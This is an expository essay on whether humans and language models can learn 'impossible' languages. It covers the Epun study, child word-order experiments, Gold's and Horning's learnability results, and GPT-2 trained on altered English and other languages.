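In *Learning the impossible*, Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) taught an invented language to a man they call Christopher. He was 31 and lived in an institution because he could not look after himself, but he could translate from about 16 languages into English. He scored between 42 and 75 on most tests of non-verbal intelligence, far below average, while his verbal scores were normal.

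The researchers thought Christopher's ability to learn languages was intact but his general reasoning was impaired. If so, he should be able to learn any rule that a human language could have, but struggle with even simple rules that no human language could have. People with normal reasoning might still work out such rules as they would a puzzle. For comparison, the researchers gave the same lessons to four first-year linguistics students.

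The language, Epun, began with ordinary grammar, including tense prefixes, case endings and verbs that agree with their subjects. The researchers told the learners that a few people in Nigeria spoke it. Christopher had sessions about once a month and did written exercises that each took him about an hour. He enjoyed Epun enough to insist on speaking it, and once asked how to say "beer" before the language had a word for it.

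The researchers then introduced rules that they considered impossible. Epun has no word for "not" in ordinary statements. Instead, a speaker makes a sentence negative by putting the verb before the subject. In the past tense, the object comes first. Both rules are structure-dependent because they refer to parts of the sentence such as subject and object, but the researchers knew of no language that had either.

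After about nine months they added a rule that depends only on counting. To emphasise a statement, a speaker attaches *nog* to the third word of its clause, whatever that word is. If the clause has only two words, *nogin* follows them. (Hyphens join the parts of a single word.)

| Epun | English | Third word |
|---|---|---|
| *fa zaddil-in ha-bol-u-nog guv* | "The man did go yesterday" | "went" |
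| *Lodon-in ha-bol-u guv-nog* | "Lodon did go yesterday" | "yesterday" |
| *mideb-in ha-panib-u nogin* | "A king did come" | none |

Christopher and the students did very differently on the first two rules and equally badly on the third:

| Rule | How the lessons presented it | Christopher | The four students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb first in negatives | Stated, with examples | 5 of 8 translations wrong at first; 4 of 8 right in the next lesson | No errors |
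| Object first in the past tense | Stated, with examples | All 6 wrong at first; all 7 wrong in the next lesson | Only one made many errors |
| *Nog* on the third word | Examples only | Did not find the rule | Did not find the rule |

Christopher usually attached *nog* to the verb or left it out. The students admitted they were baffled. They had tried many hypotheses about which type of word or phrase *nog* belonged to, but apparently none of them thought of counting.

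This is what one would expect of learners who look for rules about phrases. But the students were studying linguistics, which teaches people to look for such rules, and Smith and colleagues suspect that people with less training might have done better. The lessons also stated the rules for negatives and the past tense, while the learners had to discover the rule for *nog* themselves, so its difficulty may come partly from the teaching. With only four students, no statistical comparison is possible.

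Another Epun rule concerned verb agreement. The verb takes the feminine "they" ending after "she and I" and the singular "you" ending after "he and I". Three of the students instead used the "we" ending, as in a normal language. Christopher used the feminine "they" ending correctly, then extended the pattern by using the masculine "they" ending after "he and I". His version was as unnatural as the real rule but more regular. He was unusually attentive to word endings, so he could pick up an impossible rule if it was expressed through them.

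His other languages may have helped too. He had been spending much of his time on Greek, where the negative word comes at the front of the clause and draws the verb towards it. The researchers suggest that Greek gave him a model for Epun negatives, but that he had no such model for the past tense.

Christopher's researchers wrote in Times Higher Education that Epun had shown that universal grammar was "still operative" in him, as in everyone else. They were more cautious in their 1993 paper, where they called the results complex and said that the students' performance made any definitive explanation difficult. In *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (1997), her review of a later book about Christopher, the psychologist Elizabeth Bates was not sure that he was a true savant. If his gift for languages draws on other abilities, his failures with Epun are harder to interpret.

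### Real and unreal Italian

In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues taught native German speakers some rules of Italian or Japanese, along with "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary but broke principles of universal grammar. One unreal rule of Italian put the negative word after the third word of the sentence, so it required counting, as *nog* does.

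A scanner measured the participants' brain activity as they learned. Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that researchers have long linked to grammar, increased over time for the real rules but not for the unreal ones. The pattern was the same for Italian and Japanese, although Japanese grammar is much less like German. The researchers concluded that "biological constraints and language experience interact" in this area when people learn a new language. Others have taken the result as a sign that universal grammar has a physical basis in the brain.

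Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that the participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately as the real Italian, and at a similar rate. Some critics say that language models can't be informative about human language if they learn impossible languages as well as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that it is not clear that people learn only possible languages either.

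Both readings can be right, because accuracy shows whether people can learn a rule, while the scans concern how they learn it. Equal accuracy with different brain activity fits Chomsky's prediction that people would learn an impossible language as a puzzle. Since adults can learn impossible rules too, a model that learns one isn't, for that reason alone, unlike an adult human.

The scans are weaker evidence that the difference is innate. All the participants had used German since childhood, and German rules refer to phrases, as the rules of other human languages do. A brain region that had processed such rules for decades might respond more to new ones of the same kind, even if it had not done so initially. The researchers allow for this possibility, since their conclusion includes experience as well as biology.

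Differences in teaching could explain why ordinary Germans learned to count to the third word when four linguistics students could not. Liu and colleagues cite the German experiment as a case of adults learning a language from stated grammar rules, which is also how the student who scored 87 percent in Camlang learned. The four linguistics students, who were learning Epun, had only examples of *nog*. Perhaps people can follow a counting rule once they know it but rarely think of it themselves. That would be an inductive bias towards rules about phrases rather than a limit on what people can learn. No one seems to have tested this by teaching the same counting rule both by stating it and through examples alone.

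### Children who change the word order

Some experimenters look for inductive biases by giving people a language that goes against a common pattern and watching whether they change it. One such pattern concerns adjectives and numerals. English puts both before the noun, as in "red birds" and "two birds". Other languages put both after it, and some put them on opposite sides. Culbertson and Newport (2015), in *Harmonic biases in child learners*, give the numbers for 851 languages:

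| | "red birds" | "birds red" |
|---|---|---|
| **"two birds"** | 227 (27%) | 149 (17%) |
| **"birds two"** | 32 (4%) | 443 (52%) |

Linguists call a language harmonic if both kinds of word go on the same side of the noun. Almost 80 percent of these languages are harmonic. This could be an accident of history, since related languages inherit their word order and neighbours borrow from each other. Harmonic languages could also be common because people find them easier to learn.

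In 2012 Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre taught adults small languages with inconsistent word order. Learners heard each type of phrase in its main order 70 percent of the time and in the reverse order 30 percent of the time. Learners of mainly harmonic languages tended to use the main order more often than they had heard it. Learners of mainly non-harmonic languages often shifted towards harmonic orders. For example, someone who had heard the order of "two birds" in 30 percent of numeral phrases might use it in 60 percent of their own. Culbertson and Newport ran a simpler version of the experiment with 48 English-speaking children aged six and seven, and found a much stronger preference for harmony than in adults.

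These learners had heard every order, but Culbertson and Newport (2017), in *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, ran a harder test with languages that were never harmonic. Half the participants always heard adjectives after the noun and numerals before it, and the other half always heard the opposite. They learned from an "alien informant" in a session of about half an hour, and then described 48 pictures.

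The 34 adults reproduced the order they had heard. Almost all of the 20 children aged four and five switched to a harmonic order, which meant using an order they had never heard for one of the two types of phrase. About half of the 25 children aged six and seven did the same. The children who switched used their new order in most or all of their phrases.

The learners were as likely to put the noun first in both types of phrase as to put it last, so they weren't simply copying English, which puts it last. English could still have taught them the more general pattern of putting adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. But *A Simple Explanation for Harmonic Word Order* cites experiments in which people preferred this harmonic order even when their own language puts the two on opposite sides.

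The results for the youngest group call for some caution. Another 27 children of that age took part but were excluded, 14 of them because they gave up during the training. Among the four- and five-year-olds who remained, those who learned the words better also kept more closely to the order they had heard. Children who grow up with a non-harmonic language don't rearrange its word order. Culbertson and Newport propose that these children hear far more of their language before they start combining words, so the evidence has time to outweigh the preference.

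Children may prefer harmonic languages because they prefer simple rules in any subject, not just language. A harmonic language needs only one rule for where the noun goes, instead of two. Another possible explanation is that very young children do not yet treat adjectives and numerals as separate categories. *Language structure reflects biases in pattern learning across domains and modalities* contrasts explanations from general pattern learning with an older view, in which children set a parameter of universal grammar that puts the main word of every phrase either first or last. The children's answers to Glermi fit all of these explanations.

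Other experiments leave a rule out of the training. *With or Without a System* describes experiments in which participants learn phrases where the noun has only one other word with it, such as an adjective or a word for "this", and then choose an order for phrases with two. The training doesn't show them which order to use, yet they tend to put the adjective closer to the noun, as most languages do. Martin, Adger and colleagues (2024) report the same preference in people whose own language doesn't follow it, so they can't have copied the order from their language.

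### Learners who already have a language

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that experiments with invented languages can never avoid the influence of the participants' own languages. Even the four-year-olds had been learning English all their lives. Kallini and Potts add that the settings are very limited. The children's version of Glermi's language, for example, had no sentences, only four nouns, three adjectives and three numerals.

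Raising a child on nothing but an impossible language would separate the effects of experience from innate limits, but Kallini and Potts call this experiment "deeply unethical". Nobody can therefore check directly whether a child could acquire Epun's *nog* as part of a first language. No known language has such a rule, but this is weaker evidence of an innate limit than it seems, because migration and contact between peoples have also shaped which languages exist. Kallini and Potts propose using language models instead, since researchers can train a new model on only an impossible language without harming anyone. They acknowledge that the results will bear on people only if researchers can specify how a model's learning corresponds to a person's.

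## What mathematics says about learning a grammar from examples

Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, but mathematicians can prove what any learner, human or machine, could learn from a given kind of evidence. They usually treat a language as a set of strings, and learning as guessing the whole set from some of its members. Later results are much more favourable to learning than the best-known one, from 1967, which looks at first like a proof that children need innate grammar. The difference is mainly that the later results rest on different assumptions about the examples.

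### Gold's theorem

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that receives the sentences of a language one at a time, forever. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, but each must appear at least once, and no ungrammatical strings appear. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some point, it always guesses the right language, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed with every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

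Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages (those with a finite list of sentences) and at least one infinite language. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple version of the proof, in which an imaginary adversary chooses the sentences and watches the learner's guesses.

Take some languages that consist of laughter. The first contains only *ha*, the second contains *ha* and *haha*, the third adds *hahaha*, and so on. One infinite language contains every laugh of this kind. The adversary proceeds as follows:

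1. Repeat *ha* until the learner guesses the first language.
2. Add *haha*, and repeat both laughs until the learner guesses the second language.
3. Add *hahaha*, and carry on in the same way.

If at some stage the learner never makes the guess that the adversary is waiting for, it hears the same few laughs forever. Those laughs are all the sentences of a finite language, which the learner fails to identify. If the learner always makes the guess, the laughs get longer without end. It then hears every sentence of the infinite language but keeps changing its guess, so it fails to identify that language too.

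The languages themselves are very simple. A learner that always guesses the list of sentences heard so far can learn every finite language, but no learner can succeed on the whole class once it also includes an infinite language. Dana Angluin later found the general condition, which Johnson also reports. A class is learnable in Gold's sense only if each language in it has a finite set of telltale sentences such that no proper subset of that language that is also in the class contains them all. The infinite language of laughter has no such set, because any finite collection of laughs is also contained in one of the finite languages.

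The regular languages, which finite automata can define, include all finite languages and many infinite ones. So do the context-free languages, whose grammars can nest phrases inside phrases. Therefore, by Gold's standard, no learner can learn either class from grammatical sentences alone. A learner that is also told which strings are ungrammatical can learn both. Children seldom get this information, so many people took the theorem as support for innate grammar. They argued that children would never learn their language if they could consider every grammar of these types, so something inborn must limit the grammars they consider.

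### Rigged examples and exact success

Johnson points out that Gold's theorem covers all learners, including those that prefer simple grammars and those with poor memories. This is why two well-known objections from psychologists and philosophers fail: that Gold's learner had no biases, and that it had to test every possible grammar.

The weakness is in Gold's definition of success, which requires a learner to cope with every order of sentences, including one that an adversary designs to defeat it. Such an adversary can wait until the learner settles on a wrong grammar before introducing the next type of sentence, which parents don't do. Gold himself showed how much the order matters by proving that a learner can learn any language whose sentences a computer could list, if a certain simple kind of program generates the sequence of sentences.

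Gold's learner also has unlimited time but must end up with exactly the right language, whereas children have a few years and can settle for something close. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires her language after about 4.3 million sentences. Chater and Vitányi add in *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007) that two native speakers who differ over a single rule will disagree about infinitely many sentences, which means that neither has learned the other's language by Gold's standard.

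Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. This limit doesn't trouble calculator makers, because the problem cases don't come up in ordinary use. The sequences of examples on which learners fail in Gold's theorem may be just as rare in family conversation.

### Sentences that never occur

English-speaking children often hear *went* but hardly ever hear an adult say *goed*. If *goed* were correct, Chater and Vitányi argue, it would be an incredible coincidence that nobody used it. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence, the absence of something the learner would expect to hear if it were grammatical. It can't help Gold's learner, because the adversary who chooses the order of the examples can withhold *goed* until after the billionth *went*, even if *goed* is correct.

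Bayes' theorem gives the strength of such evidence. Suppose a tight grammar has the correct rule for English questions, while a loose one lets any auxiliary move. For a statement with two auxiliaries, the tight grammar allows one question and the loose grammar allows two. If the loose grammar makes both equally likely, each correct question a child hears is twice as probable under the tight grammar, as in Pearl's example about *what*.

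Now suppose that the child starts out strongly in favour of the loose grammar, with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the tight one. Ten correct questions, all of which fit both grammars, change the odds to

$$\frac{P(\text{tight}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{loose}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{1}{1000}\times 2^{10}=\frac{1024}{1000}.$$

The tight grammar is now very slightly ahead, and it soon pulls away:

| Correct questions heard | Factor in favour of the tight grammar | Probability of the tight grammar |
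|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

So a child could reject the loose rule even though no sentence she hears contradicts it. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues counted one sentence of the right kind in every 450. At that rate, she would hear twenty in about 9,000 sentences.

How fast the child learns depends on how often the loose grammar produces the odd question. If it did so only one time in twenty, each correct question would be only 1.05 times as probable under the tight grammar as under the loose one, and the child would need about 135 correct questions to overcome the same odds. The tight grammar must also be among the candidates she starts with.

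### Learning from typical speech

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) proved a general theorem about learners that choose the most probable grammar. He used context-free grammars in which every rule has a probability, so each grammar also determines how often each sentence should occur. The learner starts with a probability for each grammar, updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and guesses the grammar with the highest one.

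Horning assumed that one of these grammars produces the sentences, each independently of the others. He proved that as the learner hears more sentences, its chance of guessing any grammar but the best one approaches zero. (Several grammars may generate the same sentences with the same probabilities, and the best is the one that was most probable at the start.) The starting probabilities affect how long this takes but not the outcome, provided that the correct grammar's starting probability is above zero.

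This is compatible with Gold's theorem. Misleading sequences of sentences still exist, and Horning's learner may fail on them, but their combined probability shrinks towards zero.

One of Horning's examples uses ten strings: *b*, *bb*, *aa*, *baa*, *aba*, *baba*, *abba*, *bbaba*, *bbaa* and *aabb*. Each has an even number of *a*'s, counting zero as even. A tight grammar generates only such strings, while a loose one generates every string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The loose grammar is simpler, and by Horning's measure it starts out 256 times as probable. But it has four equally likely options at each letter, while the tight one has three, so each letter is 4/3 times as probable under the tight grammar. The strings have 32 letters in total, so together they are (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the tight grammar. Dividing by 256 makes the tight grammar about 39 times as probable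 as the loose one. Horning, who rounded along the way, gives 44.

Real sentences are not independent, since people answer questions and stick to a topic. Chater and Vitányi therefore allowed the speech to come from any process that a computer could carry out, with chance mixed in. Their ideal learner looks for the shortest program that reproduces everything it has heard, and uses it to predict what comes next. Let Δⱼ be the probability, on average, that its guess for the *j*th word is one that the grammar forbids. They proved that

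$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\Delta_j\le\frac{K(\mu)}{\log_2 e}\approx 0.69\,K(\mu),$$

where *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process behind the speech. The expected number of such errors is finite even if the learner listens forever, so they must become very rare. In a later paper, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) proved that a learner can recover the exact process behind a wide class of languages from samples alone.

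None of this guarantees that learning is fast. If the shortest program took a million bits, the learner could make nearly 700,000 such errors. That would be an error rate of 7 percent if they were spread over the first ten million words. The ideal learner also needs calculations that no computer can perform. Chater and Vitányi say they have shown only that enough speech contains the necessary information, not that children can learn this way.

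In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz argue that this gap matters a great deal. They explain that a learner faces a trade-off between the range of languages it can handle, the kinds of examples it can learn from, and the time and data it needs. They know of no method for learning all computable languages that would work with a realistic amount of time or data, so a practical learner has to search a smaller set of grammars.

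Horning faced the same problem. Hundreds or even thousands of simple grammars are no more complex than his even-number grammar, though only about 20 of them generate all ten strings. For grammars two or three times as complex, he expected a million or a billion candidates.

Kodner and colleagues conclude that learning theory supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It supports part of the argument, that children need something to narrow their search for a grammar, but it doesn't show that this help is specific to language.

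### Choosing phrases for child-directed speech

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, used Bayesian reasoning to test whether a learner must be born knowing that sentences consist of nested phrases. Their ideal learner could represent both regular grammars, which build a sentence word by word, and context-free grammars, which build it from phrases, but it had no innate knowledge that language uses phrases. They found that typical speech from adults to children was enough for this learner to recognize that language uses nested phrases.

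A grammar with phrases might be the better choice because it avoids repetition. "The little girl in the red dress" can be the subject or object of a sentence. A context-free grammar describes this kind of phrase once and uses it in both places, while a regular grammar has to describe it again for each. The repetition makes the regular grammar more complex, which counts against it.

The evidence for phrases thus comes from all the speech a learner hears, so the learner doesn't need the rare questions that Chomsky discussed. Perfors and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask what a learner could infer about one rule on its own, because children learn a whole system of rules at once.

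The main objection is that the researchers supplied the candidate grammars, so their learner had to choose the better one but didn't have to develop the concept of a phrase. Perfors and colleagues grant that a learner can't learn a structure it can't represent. They reply that people also use nested structures for family trees, organizations and plans, so the ability to represent them need not be specific to language.

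A preference for phrases also doesn't determine the rule for forming questions, because someone who knows that "the man who is tall" is a phrase could still form them by moving the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues say they are not trying to explain this rule, and they mention that Berwick and Chomsky think much recent work misses the original point of the argument.

### A learner that writes its own grammars

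In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) gave their learner much less to start with. It has a small set of basic operations, such as adding a character to a string, taking the first character, tossing a weighted coin, and choosing between two results. It combines these into programs that generate strings, and gives higher scores to short programs that make the observed strings probable.

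Suppose a learner sees *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, from the language in which one or more *a*'s are followed by the same number of *b*'s. A short program can generate this language. It writes *a*, tosses a coin, runs the whole program again at that point if the coin lands heads, and then writes *b*. With a fair coin, it produces *ab* half the time and *aabb* a quarter of the time. No finite automaton can define the language, because it would have to count arbitrarily many *a*'s.

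Yang and Piantadosi's operations can express any computation, so they didn't have to restrict the learner to one class of languages. It acquired many regular and context-free languages, and some more complex than either, from small amounts of data. Researchers have since trained neural networks to have a similar preference.

*Another model not for the learning of language* (2022), a letter about this work, calls the results "striking" but objects that some of the grammars belong to classes that are provably unlearnable under such conditions. The proofs don't contradict the results, since a method that can't learn every language in a class may still learn the simpler ones.

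Their objection to the scoring is more serious. Yang and Piantadosi compared the 25 most probable strings of each language with those of the learned program. On this test, a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, also did well on several languages and beat their learner on some. A good score therefore does not always mean that the learner has found the rule.

Chomsky's older complaint about mathematical models of learning is that they deal with strings and ignore how a grammar builds them. Johnson illustrates the difference between a string and its structure with two grammars that both generate *aa*, *aaaa* and so on. One adds two *a*'s at the front each time, giving the structure [[aa]aa], and the other adds one at each end, giving [a[aa]a].

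Johnson answers that the complaint doesn't undermine Gold's theorem, because a learner that can't find the right strings can't find the right structures either. The complaint does weaken positive results such as Yang and Piantadosi's. A program may generate all the right strings but give them the wrong structures, and the English rule for forming questions depends on structure.

### The bias that every learner has

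All of these learners have an inductive bias. In Horning's learner, it comes from the starting probabilities assigned to the grammars. In Yang and Piantadosi's, it comes from the learner's operations and a bias toward short programs. Even a learner that only repeats what it has heard is biased toward the smallest possible language.

People on both sides of the dispute about innate grammar accept that learners need constraints on the hypotheses they consider. Perfors and colleagues, who doubt that children need innate knowledge of phrases, write that learners "must have some constraints". Kodner and colleagues, who defend Chomsky's approach, say the same of neural networks, whose biases nobody yet understands well.

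The two sides disagree about what kind of bias children have and how strong it is. Ziv and colleagues arrange theories by how strongly they favour the patterns of human languages. Chomsky's approach has a strong bias, because it makes those patterns easy to learn and many others hard or impossible. Language models, taken as a theory of human language, have a weak bias. Ziv and colleagues also describe a learner between these two. It can represent any grammar of a type that allows nested phrases, and it picks the one that gives the shortest combined description of the grammar and the data. It has no built-in knowledge of particular rules, such as the one against "What did Ann buy bread and?"

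A theorem can't show which of these learners is most like a child. Futrell and Mahowald, who think linguists can learn a good deal from language models, want researchers to study the models' biases by finding out which languages they learn well and which they don't.

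## Training models on rules that no human language has

In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that universal grammar limits which languages people can learn. They claimed that ChatGPT and similar programs have no such limit and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If they are right, a language model can't explain why human languages have the rules they do, because it would have learned quite different rules just as readily.

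*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) mentions that the online essay linked to one experiment in support, which was Mitchell and Bowers's own *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). They used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read a sentence word by word and carry a running summary forward. Mitchell and Bowers trained them on unnatural sentence structures, such as partly reversed sentences, and tested whether they could match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The networks learned to do this with the unnatural structures too, and the weights that handled natural and unnatural structures overlapped substantially. Mitchell and Bowers took the overlap as a sign that the networks' knowledge is unlike a person's.

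Agreement is only one rule, though, and a network could master it in scrambled text while learning everything else badly or slowly. To test the claim about "equal facility", researchers have to compare how quickly and how well a model learns whole languages.

### Altering English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. Linguists have no agreed list of impossible languages. The linguist Andrea Moro, quoted in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024), defines an impossible language as one where a word's position in the sequence can rigidly determine how words depend on each other. Kallini and colleagues tested a range of languages, from random jumbles to languages with rules that look almost reasonable.

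They made all the languages by altering BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English meant to resemble what a child encounters. For each language, a program applied the same alteration to every sentence. The table shows several of these alterations applied to one sentence, with each word and the full stop counting as one token.

| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| English | She feeds the two hungry old cats every morning . |
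| Random shuffle | old She morning the . feeds every two cats hungry |
| Shuffle in windows of three | the She feeds old two hungry morning cats every . |
| Even-odd shuffle | She the hungry cats morning feeds two old every . |
| Full reversal | . morning every cats old hungry two the feeds She |
| Marker beside the verb (control) | She feed S the two hungry old cats every morning . |
| Marker four words after the verb | She feed the two hungry old S cats every morning . |

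For the even-odd shuffle, the program numbers the tokens from 0 to 9, then writes out the even-numbered ones followed by the odd-numbered ones. For the marker languages, it replaces the ending of *feeds* with a separate symbol, S for a singular subject or P for a plural one. In the control language, the symbol directly follows the verb, much as the English ending does. In the counting language, it comes four words later, even when that splits a phrase, as it does here with "the two hungry old cats".

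Another version counts tokens instead of words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits *bookshelf* into three pieces, so a marker four tokens after the verb can land inside the word. Another family of languages shuffles all sentences with the same number of tokens in the same way, and uses a different shuffle for each length. The reversed languages contain an extra symbol at a random position, and Kallini and colleagues added the same symbol to the English they used for comparison.

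Most of these alterations can be undone, which makes the comparison fair. If *f* turns each English sentence *s* into exactly one altered sentence, then *f*(*s*) occurs exactly as often as *s* did, so

$$p_{\text{altered}}(f(s))=p_{\text{English}}(s).$$

An ideal predictor would therefore reach the same perplexity on both languages. If a real model does worse on one of them, the cause lies in the model or its training. Random shuffling is different, because nobody can undo it. The ten tokens of the example have 3,628,800 possible orders, and no learner could predict which one the shuffle will produce.

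### What GPT-2 found hard

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with a little over 100 million weights, from scratch on each language. They trained five models per language, each with different random starting weights, and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences at intervals during training.

Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles for each sentence length and then the shuffles within windows, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. The even-odd shuffle and the windows of three came closest to ordinary English, but English had lower perplexity throughout training. The reversed languages came much closer to their control. For the marker languages, the control again had the lowest perplexity, though Kallini and colleagues call the differences "quite minimal".

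A small difference in perplexity can hide a larger difference on the markers, since most of the tokens in a marker language are ordinary English words. The researchers therefore measured surprisal, which perplexity averages over a whole text, at the markers' positions alone. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth has a surprisal of 4 bits. The control model gave the markers the lowest surprisal at every stage of training. It also gave the highest surprisal to the next word when the marker before it was missing. The models for the counting languages learned to predict where the marker goes, but less well, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words. People don't hear speech in GPT-2's tokens, so this last result has no obvious human counterpart.

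A third experiment examined how the marker models track number. The researchers ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced its internal activity at one point with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether its prediction changed from S to P. A change meant that the model held the information about number at that point. All three kinds of model held it at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved it to the last position before the marker. The control model did so almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. GPT-2 therefore learned the counting rule more slowly than the natural one but used much the same mechanism for both. Kallini and colleagues call this a natural solution to an unnatural pattern, whereas Mitchell and Bowers had taken a similar overlap as evidence that networks are unlike people.

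### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues point to information locality to explain why English was easier. This is the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. In the example, *She* is next to *feeds* and *every* is next to *morning*. The even-odd shuffle moves the first pair five places apart and the second pair four. Shuffling within windows of three keeps *She* and *feeds* next to each other and moves *every* and *morning* only two places apart. Reversal doesn't change any of the distances.

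This fits the order of the results quite well. Larger windows let words move further from their partners and raised perplexity more. Reversal, which keeps partners together, hardly raised it. The counting rule puts four words between a verb and its marker, so the verb is no longer the latest word when the model has to produce the marker.

GPT-2's design lets it connect words at any distance, so its preference for short distances needs an explanation. Kallini and colleagues attribute it to the training task of predicting each token from those before it. Some linguists think human languages also favor short distances because people, too, process speech as it arrives. If so, the preference needn't be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the experiments with Kallini, say such a bias may be useful for many other tasks.

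Locality alone does not separate possible from impossible languages, since fully reversed English is as local as English. It also keeps its phrases intact and may even look like a plausible language. Linguists object to it for subtler reasons, such as how reversal affects the rules that connect a pronoun to the noun it stands for.

### Counting words or finding phrases

The marker languages matter most to linguists, because a rule that places a marker by counting words, like the one for *nog* in Epun, is a standard example of an impossible rule. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) argues that the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting, because the two marker languages also differ in whether the marker is separated from its verb. GPT-2 may have struggled only with the separation.

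Structure dependence allows related words to stand far apart, as *will* and *bark* do in "Will the dog in the corner bark?", as long as the rule that places them refers to phrases. Testing for it takes two languages that both separate the marker from the verb. Hunter suggests comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the verb's object:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
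| She feed the two hungry old S cats every morning | She feed the two hungry old cats S every morning |
| She feed them every morning before S work | She feed them S every morning before work |
| She feed the cat with no S tail every morning | She feed the cat with no tail S every morning |

The phrase rule is no simpler on the surface than the counting rule. The marker can follow *cats*, *them* or *tail*, at a different distance from the verb each time, and a learner has to recognise where the object ends. If GPT-2 still learned the phrase rule more easily, it would have the kind of bias that Chomsky attributes to people.

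Some of the text for this test would be hard to make, because linguists disagree about what counts as the verb's partner in sentences like "look up the number". Hunter also proposes leaving the marker next to the verb in the natural language and placing it four words after the end of the subject in the unnatural one. But then the marker in the natural language always follows a verb, which makes it more predictable for a reason unrelated to counting. He does not predict how a model would do. Kallini and Potts welcomed his language pairs in December 2025 and left open what kind of model would show the difference.

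The first experiments therefore show that GPT-2 learns a marker beside the verb more easily than one placed by counting, but not that it learns rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting.

### Beyond English

All the languages in these experiments were versions of English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to twelve languages in *Anything Goes?*. The title comes from Chomsky, who had compared language models to a theory of physics that explains everything with the words "anything goes". The researchers used sentences translated into all twelve languages, about ten million words in English, so that every model learned from the same content.

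Eleven of the twelve languages had a lower perplexity than all their altered versions at every point the researchers checked. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, though the difference could be chance. Later in training, some of the gaps in French, Italian and Portuguese also became too small to distinguish from chance.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each throughout training, and got a very different result. The natural language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). In most cases the two learning curves were almost the same.

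Two of the alterations were essentially the same in both studies, so their results can be set side by side:

| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Translations of the same sentences | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens per language |
| Tokens | Pieces of words | Whole words |
| Natural order easier than swapped neighbours | 11 of 12 languages | 8 of 9 languages |
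| Natural order easier than full reversal | 12 of 12 languages | 2 of 9 languages |

The studies agree about swapping neighbouring words but disagree about reversing text. Locality would lead us to expect this, because swapping changes the distances between words. Reversal preserves them, so small differences in training could change the result. In a small experiment, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found reversed text much harder for GPT-2 than natural text. Near the end of training, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for natural text, but the experiment had only one training run for each language.

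Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tokens, training settings and amount of text might have reversed the direction of some results. They reply that a method for measuring how easy languages are should not be so fragile. This criticism of the method is fair, but it also applies to their own negative result. Their count of 28 out of 54 also weights tiny and large differences equally. Still, it shows that GPT-2's bias toward natural languages is too weak to appear in every reasonable set-up.

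In both studies, perplexity also failed to separate all natural languages from all altered ones. Yang and colleagues found that unaltered Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three. Their simple classifier, which sorted languages into natural and impossible by perplexity alone, scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ziv and colleagues found that Russian and Italian had higher perplexities than every altered version of the other seven languages. Languages differ in how much information they put into each word, which affects how predictable the words are even to someone who speaks the language perfectly, so a higher perplexity doesn't make Russian less possible than shuffled English. Comparing a language with its own altered versions avoids this problem.

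Yang and colleagues also tried milder changes that affect only noun phrases. They reordered phrases like "the three fantastically interesting books", using some orders that are common in the world's languages and others, such as "books three the fantastically interesting", that occur in none. GPT-2's perplexity was no higher on any of these versions than on the original languages. The researchers think this is because they had made the order perfectly regular. Real English allows exceptions like "a beautiful five days", and removing them makes text more predictable.

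They therefore added a test with minimal pairs. They measured how often models trained on natural text preferred the natural order, and how often models trained on altered text preferred the altered order. In all four languages tested, models trained on the two orders that no language has preferred the order they were trained on less often than models trained on natural text did. GPT-2 could predict text in these altered versions well overall and still have a weaker grasp of their word order.

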